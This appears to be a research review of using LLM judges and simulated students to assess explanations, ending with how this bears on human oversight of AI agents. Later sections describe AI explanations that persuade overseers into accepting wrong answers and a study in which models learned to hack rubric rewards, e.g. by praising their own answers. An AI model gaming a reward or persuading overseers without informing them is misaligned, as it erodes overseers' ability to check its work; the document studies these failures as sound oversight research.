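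The prompt gave the models the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which made the test harder. Do and colleagues also did not compare the models with real students. Some students correct themselves after "try again", as Lena would, because she had only slipped. Fine-tuning raised the selective flip score by up to 0.56, but GPT-4o-mini had written the training responses to fit the researchers' idea of a student with a misconception. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) also trains simulators on generated data, which it filters so that misconceptions, reasoning and wrong answers are consistent with one another. Such training can make a simulated student more consistent without making it more like a particular group of children.

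*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied models that were given a description of what the student knew. Teachers had practised on children simulated by GPT-5.3-chat, such as a third-grader who cannot regroup in subtraction (borrow from the next column). The researchers took 130 conversations in which the child had departed from its description at least once. In the subtraction conversations, 67% of the departures were cases where the child knew too much. When the researchers recreated such cases with the same model, it again went beyond the description in 62% of them if it was given only the teacher's last question, and in 70% to 90% if it was also given the earlier conversation.

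Xu and colleagues reasonably suggest that single-question tests may therefore miss the problem, but their selection of cases exaggerates the difference. They chose cases in which the model had failed during a conversation, so the set-ups most like the original conversation would tend to reproduce more failures even if conversation did no harm in general.

The two studies disagree about whether more capable models simulate students better. In the tests by Do and colleagues, models that could solve more problems unaided responded less selectively, while Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally leaked less knowledge. Differences in the instructions may explain the conflicting results. A more capable model can follow a detailed description of a child's knowledge more closely, but without one it can only use its own knowledge. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language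 Models* (2026) similarly argues that validity depends on specifying what the learner knows and how that changes. Extra reasoning did not reliably help in either of the first two studies.

Training on real records is more promising. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built separate simulators for 60 people learning chess, English writing or mathematics. In chess, the simulators predicted the player's move 52% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 and 45% for Maia2, a program trained on human games. In mathematics, the lead over GPT-5.4 was much smaller, 64% to 61%.

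*StudentSim* also measures how often the simulated student reaches the right answer after guidance. In chess, its simulators did so 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. The paper treats a higher figure as better, but real players often misunderstand a hint. Its chess guidance came from a language model and the recommended moves from a chess engine, so the data don't show how the players would have responded. A simulated student that recovered after every hint would score 100% on this measure but couldn't be used to tell which hints are good.

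### Training tutors on simulated learning

Researchers already use simulated learning to train tutors. Macina and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the student, without asking it to play a role, so its mistakes were real. They estimated how often it could solve a problem, had the tutor teach it a similar one, hid the tutor's words and tested it again. When the student improved, the gain was

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

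where p is the share of 16 attempts that succeed. A student who goes from 40% to 55% has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so the gain is 0.25. The tutor's reward was this gain, reduced if it used too many words, as long as an LLM judge found that it had made no false statements and had not handed over the solution.

The gain alone did little to discourage tutors from giving away solutions. A small tutor gave away the solution in 31% of dialogues when trained with the judge's two checks and in 61% when trained without them, but its students' gains were similar, at 0.25 and 0.23. Hiding the tutor's words doesn't prevent copying, because the student can repeat the solution in its own turn and keep it for the test. Macina and colleagues call simulated gain a weak way to rank tutors. The simulation may not fully explain the small differences in gain, since real students' gains also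 differed little between tutors in *StudentBench*.

The reward also changed how the tutor taught, in ways that depended on the length of the lesson. In the largest model, requests to justify an answer rose from 9% to 22% of teaching moves, and the tutor stopped assigning independent work. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, but each training dialogue covered only one.

Yang and colleagues trained a chess tutor by rewarding it partly for improving a simulated player's move. Eight competitive players judged 90.5% of its responses free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player and 75.7% for one without this training. They also rated it much higher for personalisation. But the tutor was also rewarded for describing the board correctly and for following the intended teaching style, while the GPT-5.4 version was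 not. These extra rewards could account for most of its advantage in accuracy and personalisation. Its lead was smaller for quality of guidance, which the players rated 3.31 out of 5, compared with 3.08 and 2.99 for the other two tutors. The study did not test whether anyone became better at chess.

Trying a tutor on other simulated students is one way to check that it has not just adapted to the quirks of the original one. *PEARL* (2026) tested a Socratic tutor this way, and the tutor's scores rose by 11 and 15 points with two alternative simulated students. However, different simulators may share a weakness, such as recovering after any hint. Adak and colleagues warn that tutors can adapt to learning rates or conversation patterns that don't occur in real learners, and they recommend checks with real students as well as with other models.

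### Weak models and people without context

A weak model could stand in for the recipient because it really does lack knowledge, but it may misunderstand differently from a person who lacks context. A commenter raised this objection in response to *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, a post about how badly language models explain their work to people. The commenter argued that Claude Fable would not become a clearer explainer by explaining things to the weaker Claude Haiku.

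In one of the post's examples, a coding agent wrote of a "3-submission backtest budget". An engineer who had not followed the agent's work would know each word but not what the phrase referred to. A weak model might not detect that anything was missing, yet fail to follow a long sentence that the engineer could read easily. An explainer trained on that model's progress would learn to shorten its sentences but might keep using the phrase.

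A capable model can stand in for the engineer if it hasn't seen the agent's work, because it lacks the same facts. Researchers can give it the agent's report and ask what the agent did. Another commenter proposed a similar method for training, in which the judge sees a random fragment of the text instead of the whole context. A capable model may guess the meaning of a phrase that the engineer wouldn't understand, so a right answer is only weak evidence that the report is clear, while a wrong answer is much stronger evidence that it is unclear. The approach works for facts that the model couldn't have learned in training, such as what happened in one coding session. It doesn't work for explanations of how to add fractions, because every capable model can already add them.

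Weak models can still be useful if their results don't depend on which one a researcher picks. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the first part of the reasoning written by 12 stronger models and measured how often the weaker models then solved the problem. GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems itself but ranked 11th at helping the weaker models. The rankings from two weak recipients, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, correlated at 0.90, so they reflect more than one model's quirks. The commenter's objection that models differ from people still stands, except when a weak model's job is to monitor a stronger one, because the weak model is then the actual recipient.

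To settle whether a model can replace human recipients, researchers would need to give people and models the same explanations and compare how much each group gains. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes many ways researchers validate simulated participants, including judgments of how realistic they seem and correlations between the effects found in people and in models. The correlations are more relevant here, because a simulated student could rank explanations correctly or wrongly regardless of how much it sounds like a child. The iris study comes closest to comparing people and models in this way, but it had only two kinds of explanation, and neither model responded to them as people did.

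## Changes that make judges more accurate

Panels, finer rubrics and training on expert labels can make an LLM judge agree more closely with experts, including on any mistakes the experts share. None of these methods tests what people learned from the explanations. Researchers have also asked judges what would happen if someone acted on an explanation, and have used a small sample of human results to correct judges' scores. The corrected scores can measure learning if the sample consists of test results.

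### Asking about a consequence

Suppose a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the limit, and it owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone rules the family out. A language model explains that the application failed because of the assets, which is true. But if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will turn it down because of the home.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested whether judges notice such failures. It used seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, student aid and access to shared documents, each small enough for a program to check every possible case. The program could therefore determine whether any change to the facts an explanation cites would reverse the denial while the person's request stayed the same. When a denial has several independent reasons, an explanation passes only if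 it cites at least one fact from each. In six of the seven rule sets, explanations that cited a single true reason almost never passed when there were two or more.

Twenty language models wrote the explanations. Three judges each rated 2,800 of them, all for denials with more than one reason. The judges saw the case, the rules and the explanation, and answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how well each rating separated explanations that passed the program's check from those that failed, measured by AUROC.

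| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would changing the cited facts work? | How good is it overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Even a judge that could tell perfectly whether an explanation was true would have done badly on the first question. A program that checked whether an explanation gave a real reason for the denial reached only 0.49 on these cases, where more than one reason applied. On denials with a single reason, the same check reached 0.93 for explanations by the smaller models. Truth is a good guide to usefulness when only one reason applies, but with a second reason, usefulness depends on what the explanation leaves out.

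Asking about the outcome helps less when the alternative is a general question about quality. GPT-6 Luna's quality ratings were so good partly because it had just answered the outcome question. When Arunkumar V asked each question separately, quality reached 0.89 and the outcome 0.97. The outcome question also requires a capable judge. Qwen3.8-27B did worse on it than on overall quality, presumably because it couldn't reliably work through the rules.

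The method works because the prompt contains the rules, so a judge can change the cited facts, reapply the rules and see the new decision. But an explanation can pass the check without telling the person which change to make, because the check requires only that some change to the cited facts would reverse the decision. In one experiment, three small models told people what to change. When an explanation passed the check, exactly following its advice reversed the denial only 59% to 64% of the time. The study also used language models as simulated readers, but the paper states that their responses are not evidence about people.

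Only part of the method carries over to teaching. A judge can test a tutor's explanation by applying its rule to a new problem, but this doesn't show whether Omar can follow the explanation. For 1/4 + 2/3, Tutor D, who defended 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 with marbles, would get 3/7. That is less than 2/3 alone, so the rule must be wrong. Tutor A's method gives 11/12, which is right.

A judge asked directly whether Omar will solve the next problem still has to predict, as a teacher would, because the prompt contains no rules for how Omar learns. This question may be better than asking whether the explanation is good, since it is about the result that matters, but only students' test scores could show whether it is.

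### Panels and repeated runs

MagicSchool makes AI tools that millions of teachers use. It has 21 automated evaluators, each of which checks responses for one kind of failure, such as shallow reasoning or giving away too much of the answer, and flags cases for analysts to review. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, report that most of the flags had become false alarms. After a vendor upgraded one of the judge models, the share of responses that passed the check for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, though the responses had not become less accurate.

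The team chose a judge model for each evaluator. In 16 of the 21 evaluators, the judge now reads a response up to three, four or five times, and the evaluator flags the response only if every reading finds a failure. The team also softened most of the rubrics so that only clear and substantial failures count. For example, the old flattery rubric could fail a response for three phrases of praise, while the new one fails it only if there are at least five and they visibly crowd out the teaching.

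On 2,482 artificial test cases, the old evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct (0.6%). The new ones raised 88, of which 43 were correct (49%). The new evaluators also caught all 570 responses designed to contain a severe failure, while the old ones caught 73% to 100%, depending on the evaluator.

The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence about judging explanations, because 30 of the 43 correct flags were for responses that were malformed or cut off. The seven evaluators for educational value raised only 13 flags in total. The team had also chosen its settings using the same test cases, and it checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. Part of the gain comes from a narrower definition of failure, under which a slightly shallow explanation now passes. Nobody measured how many moderate failures the new evaluators miss.

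Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, but judging from their records, the rubrics seem to have mattered most. In an early trial with three evaluators, going from one run to three with the same rubric cut flags by about 40%. If false alarms were random, three runs would have removed nearly all of them, because a judge that wrongly flags 2% of good responses would flag the same one three times in a row only 0.0008% of the time (0.02³). Most false alarms must therefore recur when the same judge rereads the same response. Requiring all three runs to agree also means missing more bad responses. If a judge catches a bad response 90% of the time and its misses are random, all three runs will catch it only 73% of the time.

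Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The errors of any two models correlated at 0.39 on average. The number of independent votes that k such judges are worth is

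$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open models were worth about 3.5 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

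The best voting rule depends on which errors the judges make. MagicSchool's judges flagged too much, so requiring unanimity for a flag made sense. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite problem when 14 models judged feedback on high-school students' faulty Python programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The best rule rejected feedback if at least four judges objected. It caught 31% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. About a quarter of the invalid feedback got past every judge, so no voting rule could have caught it.

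*Narrowing the Gap* (Lee Solano, Koutcheme and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of three judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B) to evaluate explanations of error messages for beginners learning to program in C. An explanation met a criterion only if all three judges agreed that it did. Each judge also wrote its own explanation of the error before assessing someone else's, as in *Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback* (2024). A wrong diagnosis should be less likely to persuade a judge that has already worked out the error.

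Four experienced teaching staff labelled 800 of the explanations. The table shows agreement on six of the eight criteria, measured by Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and can stay high when one label is much more common than the other.

| Criterion | Between experts | Panel with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Is technically correct | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Does not give away the solution | 0.50 | 0.74 |
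| Does not help too much | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Is suitable for novices | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Contains all critical information | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Guides with a question or statement | −0.12 | 0.08 |

The experts considered about 85% of the explanations correct, so a judge that always answered "correct" would reach an AC1 of about 0.83, higher than the panel's 0.75. The panel's averages are more informative, because they put the eight models that wrote the explanations in almost the same order as the experts did, with the untrained Llama 3.1 8B clearly last. A panel like this can probably help to choose a model, but the agreement figure doesn't show that it can pick out the wrong explanations.

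The panel was much stricter than the experts on completeness. Requiring unanimity lowers the pass rate, and each judge may also have marked an explanation down for lacking something that its own explanation contained. Lee Solano and colleagues suspect a flaw in the procedure. They also think that GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, which were both judges and explainers, favoured their own explanations despite the panel. Every judge in the study wrote its own explanation first, so it is unclear whether that step helped.

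### Finer rubrics

A detailed rubric can bring a judge's ratings closer to an expert's. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of mathematics tutoring with images, a judge with a rubric correlated with experts at 0.73, compared with 0.56 for a standard judge. But two different judges using the rubric correlated with each other at over 0.98, so they must have shared most of their remaining disagreement with the experts.

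*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern when it split rubrics from three datasets into 75 smaller criteria and clarified the wording. The judges agreed more with each other, but no more with humans. Clearer wording can lead judges to read a criterion the same way, but experts may read it differently.

The benefit also depends on the criterion. GPT-4o, given nearly the same codebook as the physicians, could rate the correctness and relevance of medical answers in CQA-EVAL, but it could not reliably rate whether they communicated risks. A judge may also fail to apply part of the rubric, as the one in *EduFair-Bench* did when it credited a tutor for a question the tutor had already answered. A judge also can't determine from a rubric, however detailed, whether Omar can compare 2/5 with 1/2.

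Adding criteria can make a judge less accurate if an explanation must pass every one. Suppose a rubric has ten items, and the judge wrongly marks each one as failed 2% of the time. If these errors are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of good explanations. MagicSchool had this problem, and for 11 evaluators it replaced checklists with a judgment of the whole response. Separate items are safer when the score is their average, because one mistake then has a small effect.

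### Training on expert labels

Fine-tuning on expert labels can teach a judge distinctions that are hard to describe in a prompt. It raised GPT-4o-mini's macro F1 to 99% on the teaching acts in ReWIRED. But a judge trained for one labelling scheme may be of little use for another. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested five models trained as judges or content filters. Biskupski and Kleber concluded that most such models are too specialised for general judging. One of them, Prometheus 2, gave unexpected results with any prompt except its developers' own. Most of the tasks involved detecting harmful content, and one person labelled all the data, so the study is weak evidence about judges of teaching.

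Training a judge on experts' ratings also passes on the experts' errors. Tutors tend to overestimate how much their students have understood. A judge trained on tutors' ratings would learn to do the same, which would raise its agreement with new ratings by tutors. Training on students' test results would avoid passing on this error, but few datasets contain them, and one student's improvement on a short test is mostly noise.

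Expert labels can also be useful without being used for training. Jain and colleagues used them to estimate how often each of the 14 judges accepted valid feedback and rejected invalid feedback, then used these rates to adjust the judges' totals. With labelled feedback from five models, they could estimate the share of valid feedback from a sixth to within 1.2 percentage points, compared with a largest error of 2.8 points for the four-vote rule. The adjustment doesn't improve the verdict on any single piece of feedback, and it assumes that a judge is equally accurate whoever wrote the feedback. That assumption was far from true in the BEA competition, so collecting some new human results for each tutor is safer.

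### Correcting scores with a sample of human results

Prediction-powered inference combines cheap scores for many items with human results for a few of them. The judge scores all N items, and researchers obtain human results for a random sample of n. The estimate of the average human result is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (H_j - J_j)$$

where J is the judge's score and H the human result. The first term is the judge's average over everything. The second is the average amount by which the judge was too low (or, if negative, too high) in the sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is correct on average, however biased the judge is. If H is an expert's rating, the correction brings the average into line with the experts and keeps any error they share. If H is a test result, the experts' opinions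 no longer matter.

Suppose 2,000 students receive reply A. A judge reads each conversation and predicts whether the student will be able to solve 1/4 + 2/3 a week later. It predicts success for 1,400 of them, or 70%. Testing everyone would be expensive, so researchers test a random 100:

| | Solved it | Did not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge predicted success | 57 | 12 |
| Judge predicted failure | 3 | 28 |

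In the sample, the judge predicted 69 successes and there were 60, so the average difference is −0.09. The corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.09 = 0.61.

The variance of this estimate is roughly the variance of the judge's scores divided by N, plus the variance of the differences divided by n. Here that is 0.21/2,000 + 0.142/100, or about 0.0015, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The 100 tests alone would give 60% with a margin of about 10 points, and it would take about 160 tests to match the corrected estimate's margin. The judge's predictions alone would give a wrong estimate of 70%, with an apparent margin of only 2 points.

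*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's error rates instead. In the sample, the judge predicted success for 95% of the students who succeeded and 30% of those who failed. If a share θ of all students would succeed, the judge should predict success for 0.95θ + 0.30(1 − θ) of them. Setting this equal to 0.70 gives θ = 0.62, almost the same answer. This method needs many more human results when the judge does little better than guessing.

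A judge that agrees well with people still needs correcting. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows this with 860 essays by learners of English on four topics. The average score of six LLM judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters, which many researchers would consider good enough. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the scores that trained raters had given every essay did not (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06, and with so many essays these small biases were enough to produce a significant difference. After a correction with 30 human ratings per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). A similar bias towards one tutor's style could make that tutor look better than another when students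 learn equally well from both.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human results per group. Researchers should also tune the judge's prompt on other items, because a judge tuned on the sample will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere. How much the judge helps depends on its correlation ρ with the human results:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

n_eff is the number of human results needed to get the same information without the judge. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge not worth using below 0.2.

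Judges of learning may struggle to reach that level. Test results in StudentBench are so noisy that a correlation of 0.3 with individual students' gains would already be good. With 100 tests among 2,000 students, a judge with that correlation would make the 100 tests only as informative as about 109. Final scores are easier to predict, and it doesn't matter here if the judge is mainly recognising strong students, since the correction only needs predictions that track the results.

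The 61% in the example is still a success rate. To measure how much reply A helped students learn, researchers would also need a randomly assigned group that didn't see it, and they would correct the judge's predictions for that group using the group's own test results. The correction applies only to averages. It can show that the judge is too optimistic by nine points overall, but not which of the students it passed didn't understand.

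## What this means for overseeing AI through explanations

Suppose an AI agent has rewritten part of a bank's payment software, and an engineer has an afternoon to decide whether the new version should go live. That is far too little time to read all the code, so the engineer reads the agent's explanation of what it changed and why the change is safe. If the explanation informs them well, they may decide nearly as well as if they had read everything, but otherwise their approval is weak evidence that the code is safe, and they may not realise it.

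A language model could read the same explanation and rate how well it informs the engineer. The argument for trusting that rating has five premises:

1. The overseer cannot check the work directly and has to rely on an explanation.
2. Testing what the overseer has understood every time costs too much.
3. LLM judges agree with experts about explanations.
4. Experts' ratings track whether explanations inform people.
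5. The judge's agreement with experts survives when developers select explanations by the judge's scores or train explainers to raise them.

If all five premises were true, a model could decide whether an explanation had informed a human overseer. Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to want such a judge, and 3 to 5 are reasons to expect it to work.

### Why anyone would want a judge

Paul Christiano's *Human arguments and AI control*, on Arbital, sets out the idea behind premise 1. It considers calling an action good if a person would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. AI systems trained to be compelling would write the explanations, so people would have to tell good actions from bad ones using arguments chosen to convince, whether or not they were honest. Christiano leaves open whether this is possible even in principle. He suggests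 trying it first with human experts who care only about their reward, such as finance professionals advising a consumer.

Premise 1 is close enough to the truth for difficult work, even though overseers can usually check something. The engineer can run tests, try a few payments and read the riskiest functions, but they can't check everything, and the explanation influences where they look. If the agent never mentions the refund code, it's less likely that anyone will open it.

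Premise 2 is partly right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 106 freelancers assess a model's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each person spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, roughly 1,700 hours in total, and experts also had to verify the correct answers. Nobody yet knows whether the change to the payment software contains a serious flaw, so an answer key for the engineer's decision can't be bought.

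However, a developer only needs to test a sample of overseers and explanations. It can use old software changes whose flaws have since been found, then correct the judge's average with the results. This would show how often explanations leave engineers misinformed, but not whether a particular explanation did.

### From the judge to the overseer

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what the judge has to recognise. Judges often match experts on teaching moves that are visible in the text, but do worse when the answer depends on the recipient or on specialist knowledge. Overseers often need help in those cases. TASTE asked models to choose between AI safety proposals, and the best judge did little better than chance.

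A defender of premise 3 could reply that developers should ask judges narrower questions. Judges become much more accurate when they have the relevant rules and are asked to predict a consequence instead of rating general quality. A judge with access to the bank's code could check whether the explanation mentions every change that affects refunds. This would catch some dangerous omissions, though it wouldn't show that the engineer understood the explanation.

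Premise 4 has the least support. In the circuit trial, explanations that judges had rated highly gave learners no detectable advantage. In StudentBench, students made similar gains with different AI tutors, even though experts could tell the tutors' materials apart. Neither study rules out a modest relationship between ratings and learning, but if the relationship is weak, a judge can agree closely with experts and still predict learning poorly.

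Developers could avoid premise 4 by comparing the judge with people's test results. That would be the best reply to the objection, but hardly anyone has collected such results, and those that exist come mostly from students learning true material. An overseer also has to deal with explanations of false claims.

### Informing and persuading

An explanation informs an overseer if it makes them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. If it makes them more likely to accept both, it has mainly persuaded them. A person can finish reading an explanation more confident and feeling that they understand, even when what they believe is false.

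In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) separately measured how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. They showed high-school graduates difficult problems from an engineering entrance exam, with answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Participants saw either the answer alone or the answer with one of four kinds of explanation.

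| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 | |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% | 16 | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 72% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 | 57% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 | 64% |

People most often said that the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, to defend an answer it was given. The one-sided argument also led people to accept the largest number of wrong answers.

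Palod and colleagues conclude that such arguments persuade without informing. Their figures support a slightly more favorable view, since the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4. But with 25 people per group and about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each, most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The helpfulness ratings are still a reason for caution. People found R1's full reasoning the least helpful, so a judge trained to predict helpfulness would rank it last, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones as well as anything else did.

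The study by Recchia and colleagues gave people time to check a model's answers. Participants knew that the model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was right most of the time. Half also got research suggestions from the same model to help them evaluate its answer. Participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer. For the questions the model had answered wrongly, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

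Participants also became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. Some of that increase is reasonable. Suppose research casts doubt on 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A person who starts out 75% confident should become 80% confident if they find nothing wrong, as will happen with most wrong answers, and 33% confident if they find reason for doubt. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 66%. In the study it rose, so people must have read too much into evidence that seemed to support the model, or into finding no evidence against it. One participant concluded that the AI had to be right because nothing they had found specifically disputed it.

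The research had some use, because people moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues also limit their conclusions to simple methods of assistance and questions with two possible answers. In an earlier experiment, they had 192 people talk to a model before answering. Participants scored 69%, or 73% if they had first read arguments for both answers, while the model alone scored 75%. Those arguments helped when the model was wrong, which fits the pattern Palod and colleagues found.

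Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the most encouraging earlier result. In the experiments by Bowman and colleagues, non-experts who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone. But on factual questions, accuracy was highest when people hadn't asked the model anything, and conversations that ended in a wrong answer were longer (5.6 turns against 4.5). Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If a model is right 75% of the time and a person knows the answers to a fifth of the questions, the person can get 80% right this way without evaluating any explanations. This strategy doesn't help when the person knows nothing that the model doesn't.

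The number of turns is weak evidence for this, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard. The pattern also didn't appear in a second task, about long stories that nobody had time to read in full. But deference could still explain the success on factual questions, and a judge reading the conversations could easily mistake it for understanding.

Overseers may be able to learn from experience which systems to trust if they find out the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant that argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one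 21%. Without this feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, but the difference was not reliable.

The researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong, so participants had little chance of noticing errors on their own. People who oversee difficult work are in much the same position. The engineer may not learn for months, or ever, whether the payment software was sound. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and that true claims were easier to argue for only when participants were already confident in their answer. In another of their experiments, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites studies in which models were more persuasive than political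 consultants or other people with an incentive to persuade.

### Choosing the best of 16 explanations

Premise 5 concerns what happens once the judge's scores have consequences. In the simplest case, selection, the agent writes 16 explanations of the same change and the engineer gets the one the judge scores highest. How much better will that explanation be than one picked at random?

Let r be the correlation between the judge's scores and the learning effect across possible explanations of this change. Assume that the 16 explanations are independent draws, and that scores and learning effects are jointly normally distributed, so that the expected learning effect rises in a straight line with the score. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in learning, measured in standard deviations of the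 learning effect, is therefore

$$\text{gain} = r \times \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_{16})] \approx 1.77\,r$$

where each Z is a standard normal variable. The gain is 0.88 at r = 0.5 but only 0.18 at r = 0.1. A perfect judge would achieve 1.77, so r is also the share of the possible improvement that the judge captures.

This rule roughly fits real data. Landesberg's judge of chatbot answers had a correlation of 0.27 within questions, so it should have captured about 27% of the possible improvement, but it captured 21%. The shortfall probably comes from ties, which are much rarer when the judge compares answers side by side.

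Judges make more mistakes when they choose among more candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for AI research agents, found that the judges were less accurate at picking out a verified piece of work when it appeared with four to seven flawed alternatives than when it appeared with only one. Some of this drop is expected, because a random guess is right half the time with two candidates and one time in eight with eight.

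A gain of 0.88 standard deviations may also be small in practice. In StudentBench, the real differences between the AI tutors' average results had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. If explanations differ as little as those tutors did, selecting with r = 0.5 would add less than half a percentage point to a test score.

Selection can even reduce learning if the judge rewards something that gets in the learner's way. Suppose each explanation has a certain amount of substance Q and a length L, which are independent and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Substance helps people learn, and extra length hinders them. The judge likes both:

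$$\text{learning} = 0.8\,Q - 0.6\,L \qquad\qquad \text{score} = 0.4\,Q + 0.8\,L + \varepsilon$$

Here ε is random error with variance 0.2, which gives the score a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and learning is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.16, so picking the highest-scoring of 16 explanations changes learning by 1.77 × (−0.16), or −0.28 standard deviations. That explanation has 0.71 standard deviations more substance than average, but it is also 1.41 standard deviations longer, and the extra length reduces learning more than the extra substance increases it.

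This judge could pass a validation study despite its negative correlation with learning. Suppose researchers test it on explanations by teachers who all write about the same amount, so that length has a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1. The judge's correlation with learning is then 0.52, because length hardly affects the ranking. The researchers would expect that using the judge to select explanations would greatly improve learning, but it would reduce learning if they used it on a model whose explanations varied more in length. Researchers therefore need to validate a judge on the kind of explanations it will choose between.

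The numbers are invented. Extra length doesn't always hurt, since a reader who lacks context may need the longer explanation. Any other trait the judge overvalues, such as technical detail or a confident tone, could have the same effect as extra length.

### Training explainers against the judge

A judge that is safe for selecting explanations may be unsafe as a training reward, because training can change what an explainer writes, while selection only picks from what it already writes. Suppose a better judge gives weights of 0.7 to substance and 0.2 to length, and its total score again has a standard deviation of 1. Its correlation with learning is 0.44, and choosing the best of 16 explanations would raise learning by 0.78 standard deviations. But a model can add words more easily than substance. If training raises substance by 0.5 standard deviations and length by 4, the judge's score rises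 by 1.15 and learning falls by 2.0. The straight-line relationship would probably not hold that far from the original explanations, but scores and learning could still move in opposite directions.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on a judge's score plus a bonus for something irrelevant, such as particular words or praise for its own answer. In six of eight runs, the model learned to earn the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the judge's score stalled or fell. On a benchmark of health questions, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

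The model found a bonus sooner when good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature. Good explanations are often long and detailed, so a model could quickly find a judge's bias toward length or detail. However, the experiment used artificial bonuses, and a real judge's biases may be weaker.

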